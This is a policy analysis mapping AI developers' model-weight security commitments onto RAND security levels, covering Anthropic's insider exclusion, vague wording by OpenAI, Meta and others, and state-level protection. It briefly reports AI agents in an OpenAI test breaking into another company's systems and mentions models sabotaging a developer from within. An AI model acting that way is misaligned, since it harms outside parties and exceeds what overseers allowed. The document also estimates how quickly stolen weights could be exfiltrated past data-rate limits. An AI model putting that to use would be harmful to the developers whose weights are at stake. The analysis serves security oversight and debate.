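| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime | Yes | OC3 | RAND places many world-renowned criminal groups here |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes | OC3 | RAND includes well-resourced ones |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | OC3 | RAND includes industrial espionage organisations |
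| Employees with no way to get access to systems that process weights | Yes | Part of OC3 | RAND includes disgruntled employees |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | OC2 | RAND puts capable groups' untargeted attacks here |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | Part of OC3 | RAND makes no exception for insiders with access |
| Insiders working for or under pressure from a state | No | OC4 or OC5 | A state's resources stand behind them |
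| State-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No | OC4 or OC5 | Leading states run operations of this kind |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attacks | No | OC4 | Their resources exceed those of a criminal syndicate |

Anthropic's standard lands near SL3 because it covers all the main outside attackers in OC3 and excludes nearly everything above them. The mention of state-sponsored programmes doesn't raise the level, because RAND classifies operations by the effort behind them. An intelligence agency that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies counts as an OC2 attacker for that operation. Assigning SL4 because the word "state" appears in Anthropic's list of covered attackers would therefore be two classes too high.

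The exclusion of the ten or so elite groups matters less than it seems to, because it doesn't cover every attacker who might use a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about. Anthropic describes the excluded groups as able to build attacks on zero-days and as having a state's resources or backing, so a criminal gang that buys a single zero-day is still in scope. A company that ignored zero-day attacks would fall well short of SL3, since RAND tells defenders at that level to assume that attackers may have zero-days.

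Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a document from the same month that explains how the company put the standard into practice, restates the scope less carefully, excluding all "advanced persistent threat"-level actors. That term is not limited to ten groups and could cover the best criminal gangs. A crosswalk based on this document would come out slightly lower than one based on the policy, although the document refers readers to the policy and reprints the relevant part in an appendix.

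ASL-3 falls short of SL3 because SL3 requires a defence against insiders as well as criminal syndicates. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises to stop the syndicates, but the only insiders it promises to stop are employees without easy access to the weights. SL2 doesn't fit either, because RAND leaves insiders out of it and assumes a far weaker attacker than the syndicates Anthropic means to stop.

An analyst who must give ASL-3 a whole number could defend either SL2 or SL3. On a strict reading of the levels, ASL-3 is SL2 because it doesn't meet the whole SL3 goal. SL3 is the nearest description, but it needs a note about insiders, and that note is more useful than the number. Google DeepMind's level 2+ has a similar problem, though its description of insiders contains no exception for staff with access.

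### What do the controls suggest?

Comparing security controls instead of attackers also puts ASL-3 near SL3. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding outline of the measures it planned for ASL-3, and the outline is still on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). It includes research tools that don't expose the weights directly, approval by more than one person for access, an insider-threat programme, an inventory of all software, decoy files that imitate model weights, and regular sweeps of the premises for intruders and listening devices. Each of these measures has a counterpart in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

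By May 2025, Anthropic had reported more than 100 new controls and described some of them. One resembles RAND's SL4 limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic called its version preliminary and experimental and didn't mention hardware enforcement, which RAND's benchmark requires, so the control deserves partial credit at most.

Another of Anthropic's controls mainly restrains insiders who are entitled to request access to the weights. An employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval before reaching the weights, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic built this control but excluded those insiders from its standard, so it did not promise that the control would stop them.

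### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly skilled spies on its staff. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated insider". It therefore excluded an engineer with access who decides to steal the weights out of greed or resentment, with no state involved. Anthropic describes the change as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Later that month, it announced that it had activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

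The term "sophisticated insider" is confusing because it refers to access, not skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. A skilled hacker in the sales department without such access therefore counts as basic, while a newly hired engineer who can request it counts as sophisticated.

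Anthropic doesn't say how many people the revision covers, so it is unclear how minor the revision was. The company also doesn't define "systems that process model weights", which could mean a small number of tightly controlled servers or any machine on which a Claude model runs.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) exposed another disagreement, over who counts as an insider. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it will stop. Habryka argued that a team at one of those companies, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. If so, Anthropic was breaking its own policy.

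Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the May change put the scenario out of scope. He argued that staff at a cloud provider can be insiders too, because anyone with authorised access poses much the same problem, whoever employs them. He cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

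Habryka answered that the people he had consulted thought the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people, whereas Karnofsky's version would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka thought this objection did not apply, because the footnote refers to access to systems that process the weights, a much broader category than permission to open the weights themselves.

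RAND's usage partly supports Habryka. RAND gives company employees as its example of an insider threat and lists vendors with access to information under supply-chain attacks instead. Anthropic's policy also refers to "internal employees" in its list of attackers. Karnofsky's reading makes sense for security, but few outsiders would have reached it from the text. He said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

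RAND puts corporate espionage teams in OC3, and Anthropic names them as attackers it will stop. But if cloud providers' staff count as insiders, a team working for a company that hosts the weights would be out of scope, and ASL-3 would be further from SL3 than the table above suggests.

### Does weakness to insiders mean weakness to everyone?

Stein-Perlman thinks the exclusion undermines the rest of the standard. He argues that it probably covers many employees, and that many attackers can hack an employee and then do whatever that employee can do. So a company that can't stop its own engineers from taking the weights can't stop a criminal gang that has taken over an engineer's laptop, even if it has promised to stop criminal gangs.

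Most of the steps are well supported. RAND treats defences against insiders as defences against outsiders too, because they also work against attackers who pose as employees or break into employees' devices. Anthropic's list of ways to steal weights begins with compromised employee devices and mentions phishing for passwords.

The weak step is the assumption that an excluded employee could succeed. When a standard excludes someone, the company doesn't promise to stop them, but its security controls remain in place. Anthropic wrote that its approval system makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights. That seems right, because a gang with an engineer's password would still need the physical key and a colleague's agreement.

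A patient intruder could get around this by leaving software on the engineer's laptop and waiting for a legitimate request to be approved. The main remaining protection would then be the limit on outgoing data. Suppose, for illustration, that approval lasts eight hours and data can leave at one megabyte per second (Anthropic publishes neither figure). The intruder could copy about 29 gigabytes per session, less than 3 percent of a one-terabyte model. Copying all of it would take about 35 sessions, which would give someone a good chance of noticing. If the limit were a hundred times higher, one session would be enough to copy the whole model.

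In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. That implies they weren't yet low enough, which supports Stein-Perlman's case.

Unlike a hacker, a real insider also knows which reasons a colleague will accept and what the monitoring is designed to detect, and can spend months preparing. A company can therefore be fairly safe from hacked accounts but not from the people who own them. Stein-Perlman's conclusion is too strong if he means that one weakness strictly implies the other, but his warning that the exclusion could seriously weaken security is reasonable, particularly if many people are excluded.

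Bribery is a harder case for Anthropic's policy, which covers criminal gangs but excludes insiders. If a gang pays an engineer to steal the weights, the policy doesn't specify which rule applies. The case is plausible, since RAND lists bribes among the ways to steal weights and its experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. If the exclusion applies, Anthropic's promise to stop organised crime doesn't cover gangs that bribe insiders.

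### Does Anthropic's reason hold up?

Stein-Perlman presumes that Anthropic changed the footnote because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Anthropic reviewing its threat models just before a launch and deciding that one requirement was unnecessary. No public evidence shows which happened.

Anthropic argued in the policy's changelog that neither of the two dangers behind ASL-3 calls for protection against these insiders. For weapons, the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that the relatively small number of employees capable of theft doesn't change the risk much. For automated research, the main danger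 is a model that sabotages the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

The argument about weapons is somewhat persuasive. A jailbreak needs no inside access and can spread to anyone with an account, whereas few employees would risk prison to steal a model. If jailbreaks are common, insider theft adds little to the risk from weapons.

But one theft can also reach many people. If an employee posts the weights online, everyone can get them, and Anthropic can't take them back, though it can patch a jailbreak after discovering it. Anthropic wrote in the activation report that stolen weights could give malicious actors the persistent, unrestricted access that is "central to our threat model". The company also introduced new filters alongside ASL-3 to make universal jailbreaks much harder to find. The better those filters work, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from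 theft.

The argument about automated research is weaker. Sabotage by the model is a real concern that better security for the weights would do little about, but theft could also do harm. A rival that stole a model able to do a junior researcher's job could use it to speed up its own work. Google DeepMind gives much the same reason for recommending level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research.

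ASL-3 also has to suffice for a long time, because under the 2025 policy Anthropic's next research threshold, which requires ASL-4 security, applies only once a model roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It set the threshold at two years of such growth within one year, or roughly 1,000-fold. A model that made progress 50% faster would be extremely valuable to a competitor or a government, but the research thresholds would require only ASL-3 for it. Anthropic's reasoning about insiders is most convincing for a model that has just reached the first threshold, and it becomes less convincing as models approach the second.

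## Why do vague definitions defeat the mapping?

An analyst can place Anthropic's ASL-3 near SL3, then debate how insiders affect that placement. Most other developers' policies are too vague to place even roughly. NVIDIA's promise of "rigorous security protocols" fits every level from SL1 to SL5, since a security team at any level could call its protocols rigorous.

A vague phrase prevents an analyst from assigning a RAND level only when reasonable readings of it lead to different levels and nothing else in the policy helps the analyst choose between them.

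### What a policy has to specify

RAND defines each level by an attacker and a rough chance of stopping that attacker. To match a policy to a level, an analyst needs the developer to settle five points:

1. Who the attacker is. "Malicious actors" covers both a bored teenager and an intelligence agency.
2. How much effort the attacker makes. RAND classifies operations, so the same criminal group could mount an OC2 attack in a few weeks or an OC3 attack over several months.
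3. How reliably the attack must fail. Making theft harder is a much weaker promise than making it unlikely.
4. Which assets the protection covers. Besides the finished weights, a company may hold backups, partly trained versions and copies in other companies' data centres.
5. When the protection applies. A thief can take weights as soon as training produces them, which may be months before the public launch.

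RAND itself attaches no probability to "likely", so a developer can be equally imprecise about reliability and still be assigned a level. But it has to give some idea of how often the defence may fail.

### How five policies measure up

The table applies these five points to OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The OpenAI row combines documents from April 2025 and May 2026, and the Meta row uses Meta's April 2026 framework. The other three rows describe the policies that METR compiled in December 2025.

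| Developer | Attacker | Effort | Reliability | Assets | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High standard | "External and internal adversaries" | Not stated | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Model weights; the 2026 list specifies "unreleased" ones | While OpenAI develops a High model |
| Meta | Internal and external threat actors | Not stated | "Prevent" theft, but at the top tier only as far as practicable | Model weights | After Meta rates a model High or Critical, and before it considers deployment |
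| Amazon | Not stated | Not stated | "Appropriate" safeguards | Model weights | Before public deployment of a model that crosses a threshold |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Not stated | Not stated | Model weights | Depends on the model's risk level |
| NVIDIA | Not stated | Not stated | "Rigorous" protocols | Model weights | Limits on staff access apply at first, for an unstated period |

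None of the five companies states how much effort it expects from an attacker, and only Microsoft narrows down who the attacker is.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. For High models, OpenAI requires six groups of security practices: threat modelling, layered defences, access management, secure development, day-to-day operational security, and auditing. The practices are sensible, but many are too general to test. For example, OpenAI says it will "embrace" zero trust principles, meaning that its systems should check every request, even one from inside the company's network. It's hard to see what evidence would show that it had failed to do so.

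OpenAI also aligns its practices with established standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. This helps less than it seems to, because FedRAMP has several baselines of very different strength and OpenAI doesn't specify which one it means.

It is unclear whether the list is even binding. OpenAI introduces the appendix as illustrative examples that readers shouldn't treat as definitive, but then writes in the security section that it "will require" the practices. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called it "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these", so his estimate of "SL2 or slightly better" is best read as a guess.

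In the same appendix, OpenAI is more exact about safeguards against misuse. It pairs each type of safeguard with ways to measure it, such as how often testers succeed with a given amount of resources. That measure combines effort and reliability, two of the points missing from its security standard. OpenAI could test protection against theft the same way, but it gives no comparable measures for it.

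**OpenAI's Critical standard.** In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. In August 2026 it had early evidence that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

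The September announcement covers harm from malicious users and from unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI doesn't discuss harm from stolen weights, and neither post sets a Critical standard for protecting them. This is a serious gap because several of Astra's safeguards depend on OpenAI running the model. A thief with a private copy would face no account checks, no outside monitoring and no limits on who can use the most advanced cyber capabilities.

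OpenAI tightened security in its research systems that summer, after AI agents running one of its cybersecurity tests broke into another company's systems. It isolated risky workloads from the internet and reduced standing access privileges. Those changes would probably hinder some thieves too, but OpenAI doesn't say which ones.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect the weights of models at its Critical tier only as far as was "commercially practicable". The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that document in April 2026, still limits the promise. It says Meta will tighten access to the weights of Critical-tier models to prevent theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". At the High tier, one step down, Meta promises tighter access and other security protections with no such limit, so, read literally, its promise is weaker for the more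 dangerous models.

Meta probably didn't intend this, and may only be admitting that a Critical model would attract attackers whom no company can reliably stop. But an analyst can't map "commercially practicable" to a level without knowing how much security Meta considers practicable. If Meta could afford SL3 but judged SL4 too expensive, the phrase would mean SL3, and a bad financial year could lower that level without any change to the text.

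The limit also matters more than it did in 2025. Under the old framework, Meta planned to stop developing a Critical model if it couldn't mitigate the risk. The April 2026 version replaces "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", so Meta may keep working on a Critical model if it can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Meta acknowledges that the necessary restrictions on weights are incompatible with active development, which requires more people to work with the model.

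Meta writes in its framework that it has considered "both state and non-state actors". The sentence is about people who might use a model to cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't commit Meta to keeping those people away from the weights. An analyst who found the phrase through a keyword search could mistake it for a commitment to SL4 or higher.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to a policy that an analyst could map. Microsoft aims to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. SL3 is the obvious match, because RAND's OC3 consists of criminal syndicates and insiders.

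Microsoft's promise is hard to map to a RAND level because of the word "most". RAND's SL3 requires a good chance of stopping an OC3 operation, while Microsoft's phrase refers to a share of all cybercrime groups, many of which are much weaker than OC3. A company could stop nine groups in ten and still lose its weights to the tenth, which might be the only one capable of an OC3 operation. Against outsiders, Microsoft's promise could therefore mean anything from SL2 to SL3. It is also unclear whether "most" applies to insiders.

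Amazon describes its controls in some detail but does not say which attackers they are meant to stop. The main rule in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is that a model that crosses a threshold will not be publicly deployed without "appropriate risk mitigation measures". This is reasonable for misuse by customers but does less against theft, because the weights are already worth stealing while the model is still in testing. NVIDIA does not specify an attacker or list its controls.

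### A worked example: OpenAI and SL3

When a developer does not usefully specify an attacker, an analyst can still compare its controls with RAND's benchmark. OpenAI is a good test because it has published two lists of controls. The newer list is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI states that this document and the *Preparedness Framework* together describe its practices.

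The table compares both lists with eight measures from RAND's SL3 benchmark and two from its lower levels. "Matched" means OpenAI describes a control of the same kind, "unknown" means its wording could include the measure, and "absent" means neither list mentions anything similar.

| RAND measure | What OpenAI describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption (below SL3) | Encryption of weights in storage and in transit | Matched |
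| Software updates (below SL3) | Consistent patching of known flaws | Matched |
| Approval by more than one person | "Multi-party approval" among the access controls on weights | Matched |
| Insider-threat programme | Screening and training of staff, and monitoring for unusual activity | Matched |
| Access only through software that makes copying hard | Limited, monitored access through an interface, with a cap on the rate | Unknown: staff may have other routes to the weights |
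| Attack testing by an elite outside team | Internal and external assessments, including simulated attacks | Unknown: OpenAI doesn't state how skilled the outside testers are, or whether they try to steal weights |
| Two independent layers of security | "Overlapping and complementary" controls | Unknown: one failure might defeat several of them |
| Inventory of all software | Vetting and monitoring of suppliers and software libraries | Unknown: vetting may not cover everything in use |
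| Sweeps of the premises for intruders and listening devices | Inspections of the buildings that host the weights | Unknown: OpenAI doesn't state what inspectors look for |
| Decoy files that imitate weights | Nothing | Absent |

OpenAI matches two of the eight SL3 measures. If every unknown turned out in its favour, it would match seven. The evidence is therefore consistent with OpenAI having barely started on SL3 or having almost finished.

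A generous analyst would rate OpenAI SL3 because it covers most of the benchmark's themes. A cautious analyst would count only clear matches and assign SL2. A strict one would assign no level, because RAND's full benchmark has dozens of other items and OpenAI's published lists don't show that it meets all of them, even at SL2.

SL4 isn't ruled out either. OpenAI calls its 2026 list "non-exhaustive", so it may have stronger controls that it doesn't mention. It does restrict what running models can send out, which resembles RAND's SL4 limit on outgoing data. But RAND calls for hardware to enforce that limit, and OpenAI doesn't specify how its restriction works, so an analyst would need much more evidence to justify SL4.

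The term "external adversaries" in OpenAI's High standard covers attackers of any capability, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible security levels. Read literally, it would put the standard at SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024 and which OpenAI surely didn't intend.

The single "absent" result is also weak evidence. Decoys work best when thieves don't know that some of the files are fake, so a company has a reason not to disclose them. Anthropic mentioned decoys in its outline for ASL-3, but OpenAI might use them without saying so.

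OpenAI's rating on multi-party approval, meaning approval by more than one person, depends on which document the analyst reads. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote only that access to models "may require additional approvals", which would count as unknown. The 2026 document lists multi-party approval as an existing control. OpenAI may have added the control between the two documents, or it may have described an old one more clearly. Either way, an analyst who missed the newer document would rate OpenAI lower.

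The 2026 list is also unclear about which weights it covers. OpenAI describes the protection of "unreleased" model weights, a phrase that appears in California's law too. It most naturally means weights that OpenAI hasn't published, including those of models that customers use over the internet. But it could mean only the weights of models that OpenAI hasn't launched yet, in which case the list wouldn't cover the weights of the company's current products.

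### Do developers have good reasons to be vague?

Developers can defend loose wording with three main arguments: controls change quickly, details help attackers, and a company that commits to a goal can adopt better methods as they appear. All three have some merit, but they don't justify every omission in the table of policies.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the argument that security controls change too quickly to define in detail. Within weeks of the incident that summer, OpenAI had rebuilt parts of its research environment and written new rules for isolating workloads. A detailed list of controls from April 2025 would have been out of date, and a company that had promised to follow it might have kept a worse control to stay consistent.

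That is a reason to keep controls out of a policy that the company revises about once a year, but not out of every document. Meta plans to include an overview of its weight security in the reports it publishes with new models, which seems a better place for details that change. The argument doesn't apply to naming attackers, because a company's choice of whom to defend against should change much more slowly than its software.

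Secrecy is the strongest argument for vague definitions, at least for some details. If a company published the exact rate of outgoing data that triggers an alarm, an intruder could copy the weights at just below that rate without setting it off. Publishing the location of every backup, or the weaknesses that hired testers found last month, would be worse.

Naming an attacker class reveals far less than describing the defenses. A criminal gang that learns a company is aiming for SL3 still doesn't know how the company detects intruders or where it keeps the weights. The main drawback is that a developer who names criminals but leaves out states admits that a state might succeed. A capable intelligence service probably assumes this already. Anthropic has published which attackers it means to stop and which it excludes, so at least one leading developer considers the drawback acceptable.

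Developers also apply the secrecy argument unevenly. OpenAI published its 30-minute target for raising an alert when a model misbehaves, the point at which staff should pause the model, and the share of computing power the monitoring uses. Some of that could help an attacker trying to misuse a model inside OpenAI's systems. Meta's example of a minimum score for biological weapons requires a model to refuse or answer safely in at least 80 percent of cases on one test, and in 40 percent under typical attacks. Neither company gives even a rough figure for how often an attempt to steal its model weights should fail.

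A precise estimate of the chance of theft would mostly be guesswork, because a company can run thousands of automated attacks on a model's refusals and count the successes, but it can't stage thousands of realistic theft attempts. Still, a developer could state that it aims for a better than 80 percent chance of stopping one OC3 operation, and describe in general terms how it tests this. An analyst could map that statement to a RAND level despite its uncertainty.

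The argument that security goals leave room for better methods holds for Google DeepMind, which adopted RAND's principles without its list of measures, but not for OpenAI or NVIDIA, because neither has stated a goal that would identify a RAND level. A developer can reasonably ask for freedom over its methods once it has named the attacker it intends to stop. Otherwise, outsiders can judge only its controls, and if those are vague, they have no basis for assigning a RAND level.

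In METR's collection, Microsoft similarly defends its qualitative capability thresholds on the grounds that they offer "important flexibility" while the science of assessing AI risk is young. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model is dangerous, which is hard to measure. But the abilities of criminal gangs and insiders are much better understood, so a company can't use the same uncertainty to justify not naming them.

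These arguments justify leaving out most technical details and exact test results, but not the attacker or the rough effort expected. They also give companies almost no reason to leave out which assets they protect and when. For example, a company that says it protects every copy of the weights from the start of training tells a thief nothing useful.

Cost is a more candid reason, and Meta at least mentions it. In his AI Lab Watch post, Stein-Perlman suggests that companies state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and acknowledge when they fall short of it. Meta could do this by naming the attacker it would like to stop at the Critical tier and explaining which attackers it can't afford to stop, so that readers could see the gap "commercially practicable" refers to.

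Developers may also prefer vague definitions because specific promises are easier to break, though they are less likely to put that reason in writing. Because Anthropic's policy named types of attackers, Habryka could argue that the company was violating it, and an Anthropic employee ended up debating in public who counts as an insider. An outsider would struggle to prove that NVIDIA's protocols weren't rigorous. California's law adds to the pressure by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. No public evidence shows that any of these companies chose loose wording for this reason.

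## Where do developers stop short of protection against states?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all published policies on securing their model weights. None of the four explicitly commits to stopping attacks by governments regardless of what its competitors do, so none has made a clear, unconditional commitment to SL4, let alone SL5.

Some developers don't include states among the attackers they aim to stop. Others recommend protection against states but want the whole field to adopt it. Still others promise this protection without defining it.

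| Position on states | Who has taken it | RAND level the text suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded or left out | Anthropic, under ASL-3, for states that target it; Microsoft and xAI, whose security goals mention only non-state attackers | Up to about SL3 |
| Recommended if the whole field adopts it | Google DeepMind, for models that fully automate AI research; Anthropic, since February 2026 | SL4 |
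| Promised but undefined | Anthropic, under ASL-4, until February 2026; Magic, "eventually"; G42, in loose wording | SL4 or SL5 |

The table omits OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA because their published standards don't make clear whether they cover states. Anthropic appears in every row because it has held each of the three positions at some point since May 2025, so its policy is the best place to see how one position turns into another.

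### Anthropic's ASL-4 promise

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress needed at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect its weights from "state-level adversaries". Anthropic added that such a model might need a higher standard. It also expected to require ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

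Anthropic never published what ASL-4 consisted of. It had promised to do so before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. It wrote that it believed the policy's safeguards were achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning".

Researchers at GovAI treat ASL-4 security as equivalent to SL4. That is a fair reading of the minimum, but the remark about a higher standard suggests SL5.

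### What did version 3 change?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the series of future safety levels with a table. For each capability threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. Another lists its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

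Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this structure. These are the rows that deal with theft of weights:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
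| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | At least the ASL-3 protections | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research projects on extreme security, and close monitoring of internal development | Roughly SL4, plus safeguards against malicious insiders with full access |

In the first row, Anthropic's plan is stronger than its recommendation. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, which suggests about SL2 because RAND describes OC2 attackers as "professional opportunistic". Its plan, ASL-3, is closer to SL3. In the second row, the recommendation is stronger than the plan.

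Anthropic's own plan sets no security level for the models in the third row, those that could automate the company's research. Such a model would almost certainly cross the first weapons threshold too, so ASL-3 would still apply to it in practice. But the new policy no longer includes the security standard that the 2025 policy set specifically for these models.

Anthropic also changed how it describes ASL-3. In 2025, ASL-3 was a security standard that listed which attackers were in and out of scope. The version 3 table describes it as a set of existing protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", that Anthropic will keep at least as strong, and lists no attackers. To classify ASL-3 by the attackers it covers, an analyst now has to use a policy that Anthropic has replaced.

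### How firm is "roughly SL4"?

Anthropic would base its recommended security level on the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible industry-wide safety regime", so the level depends on politics as well as technology. Members of the regime wouldn't count as threats to one another's weights. Developers might need less than SL4 if every major power joined, but they would need SL5 on RAND's scale if one leading intelligence power stayed out and made theft a top priority.

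Anthropic's stated goal is also more demanding than the security level it recommends. For models that automate AI research, it wants a strong argument that stolen weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even from people backed by "top-tier states". Because the goal covers these attackers, and a model this valuable could easily justify an OC5 operation, the recommendation should arguably be SL5.

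The threshold for automated research has also moved. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Anthropic clarified in July that the second condition isn't met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. That makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to which models need protection from theft, because a model that keeps progress steady despite such a slowdown would still be extremely useful to a thief.

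Anthropic did keep a conditional route to something like SL4. It made two commitments for models at this threshold:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will delay development as needed while it keeps its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary.

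Neither covers a close race in which one competitor has weak security, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic said in February that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. In such a race, it would still have to make a "significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it would not necessarily delay anything. It says it remains free to pause and would strongly consider it.

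Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. This is a particular problem for weight security because developers keep the details of their defenses secret. A company could reach SL4 and have no easy way to prove it to a rival whose commitment depends on knowing.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic now publishes its plans for stronger security in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as subject to change, and its policy says they are not hard commitments. As of 19 October 2026, the main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027.

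The public version of the roadmap doesn't name the attackers these improvements should stop, and Anthropic redacted parts of it partly to avoid helping them. An analyst therefore can't assign the goal a RAND level.

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up top-level research as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But if the general hardening takes until its July deadline, it could come several months after the models that need it most.

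The roadmap also had "moonshot" projects in case Anthropic became a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company listed seven candidates in February, including continuously vetting staff in high-risk roles and studying confidential computing for the whole life of a model. By April it had started on two of them.

One was a small mock research environment on isolated networks, meant to test how much extreme security would slow people down. It is directly relevant to SL5, whose benchmark calls for an isolated network. The other, originally called provable inference, checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It is meant to counter tampering and would do little to stop anyone from copying a model.

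In May, Anthropic moved the first deadline for the mock environment from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into general hardening. It was also "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October it had made more progress than that suggested. It had built prototype environments, listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but had not focused on the physical security they would also need. Its update includes no figure for the loss of productivity.

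Anthropic then counted both projects as broadly complete and took them off the roadmap. The remaining goals include having centralised records of AI development, monitored by AI, by 1 January 2027. No dated goal is now specifically about stopping the best-resourced attackers from stealing weights.

### Google DeepMind's condition

Google DeepMind reached a similar position a year before Anthropic. When it added RAND's levels to its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's protections do much less good if others don't adopt them. It recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of AI research teams at Google, but emphasises that the whole frontier field has to adopt this level.

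Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) applies the same reasoning more broadly. Adopting the mitigations would reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The overview no longer includes a warning that the company's own adoption might depend on what others did, but this changes little, because Google DeepMind can still judge its security adequate if it matches the protection of similar models.

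Google DeepMind and Anthropic both cite a collective action problem, but they make different arguments. Google DeepMind argues that protecting one model achieves little if a thief can get an equally capable one elsewhere. Anthropic argues that a developer that slows down to secure its models may let a less careful one take the lead.

Both arguments are weak for a developer that is clearly ahead, because a thief has no equally capable model to steal instead and the developer has time to spare. Anthropic accepts this and promises to delay in that case. Google DeepMind's condition has no such exception, so as written, the company could decline SL4 even if no other developer had an equally capable model.

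### When may a developer lower its safeguards?

The 2025 policies handled competition mostly through exceptions, which let a developer lower its safeguards if a rival did less.

GovAI traced how Anthropic's exception grew. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The policy's second version, in 2024, broadened it to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In version 3, Anthropic no longer needs an exception for state-level security, because it starts from the lower level and moves up only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

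The new policy reverses the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to publicly acknowledge the overall risk if it lowered its safeguards. Now it must find strong evidence about its competitors before the higher level becomes binding. Its regular Risk Reports must still discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets the matching recommendation, so readers should at least learn of any gap.

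OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still has the older kind of exception, which lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards when a rival is less careful. Any reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival. However, the level of protection this promise requires depends on the rival's own security. If the rival were at SL1, OpenAI could keep the promise at SL2.

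### The case for SL5

Some people think SL4 would be too weak even if the whole industry adopted it. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argued that once AI speeds up total AI research more than fivefold, developers need protection against very well-resourced states, which the commenter equated with SL5 or better. The essay seemed to postpone that level of security until models were broadly superhuman, which the commenter thought was too late.

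The argument depends on several premises:

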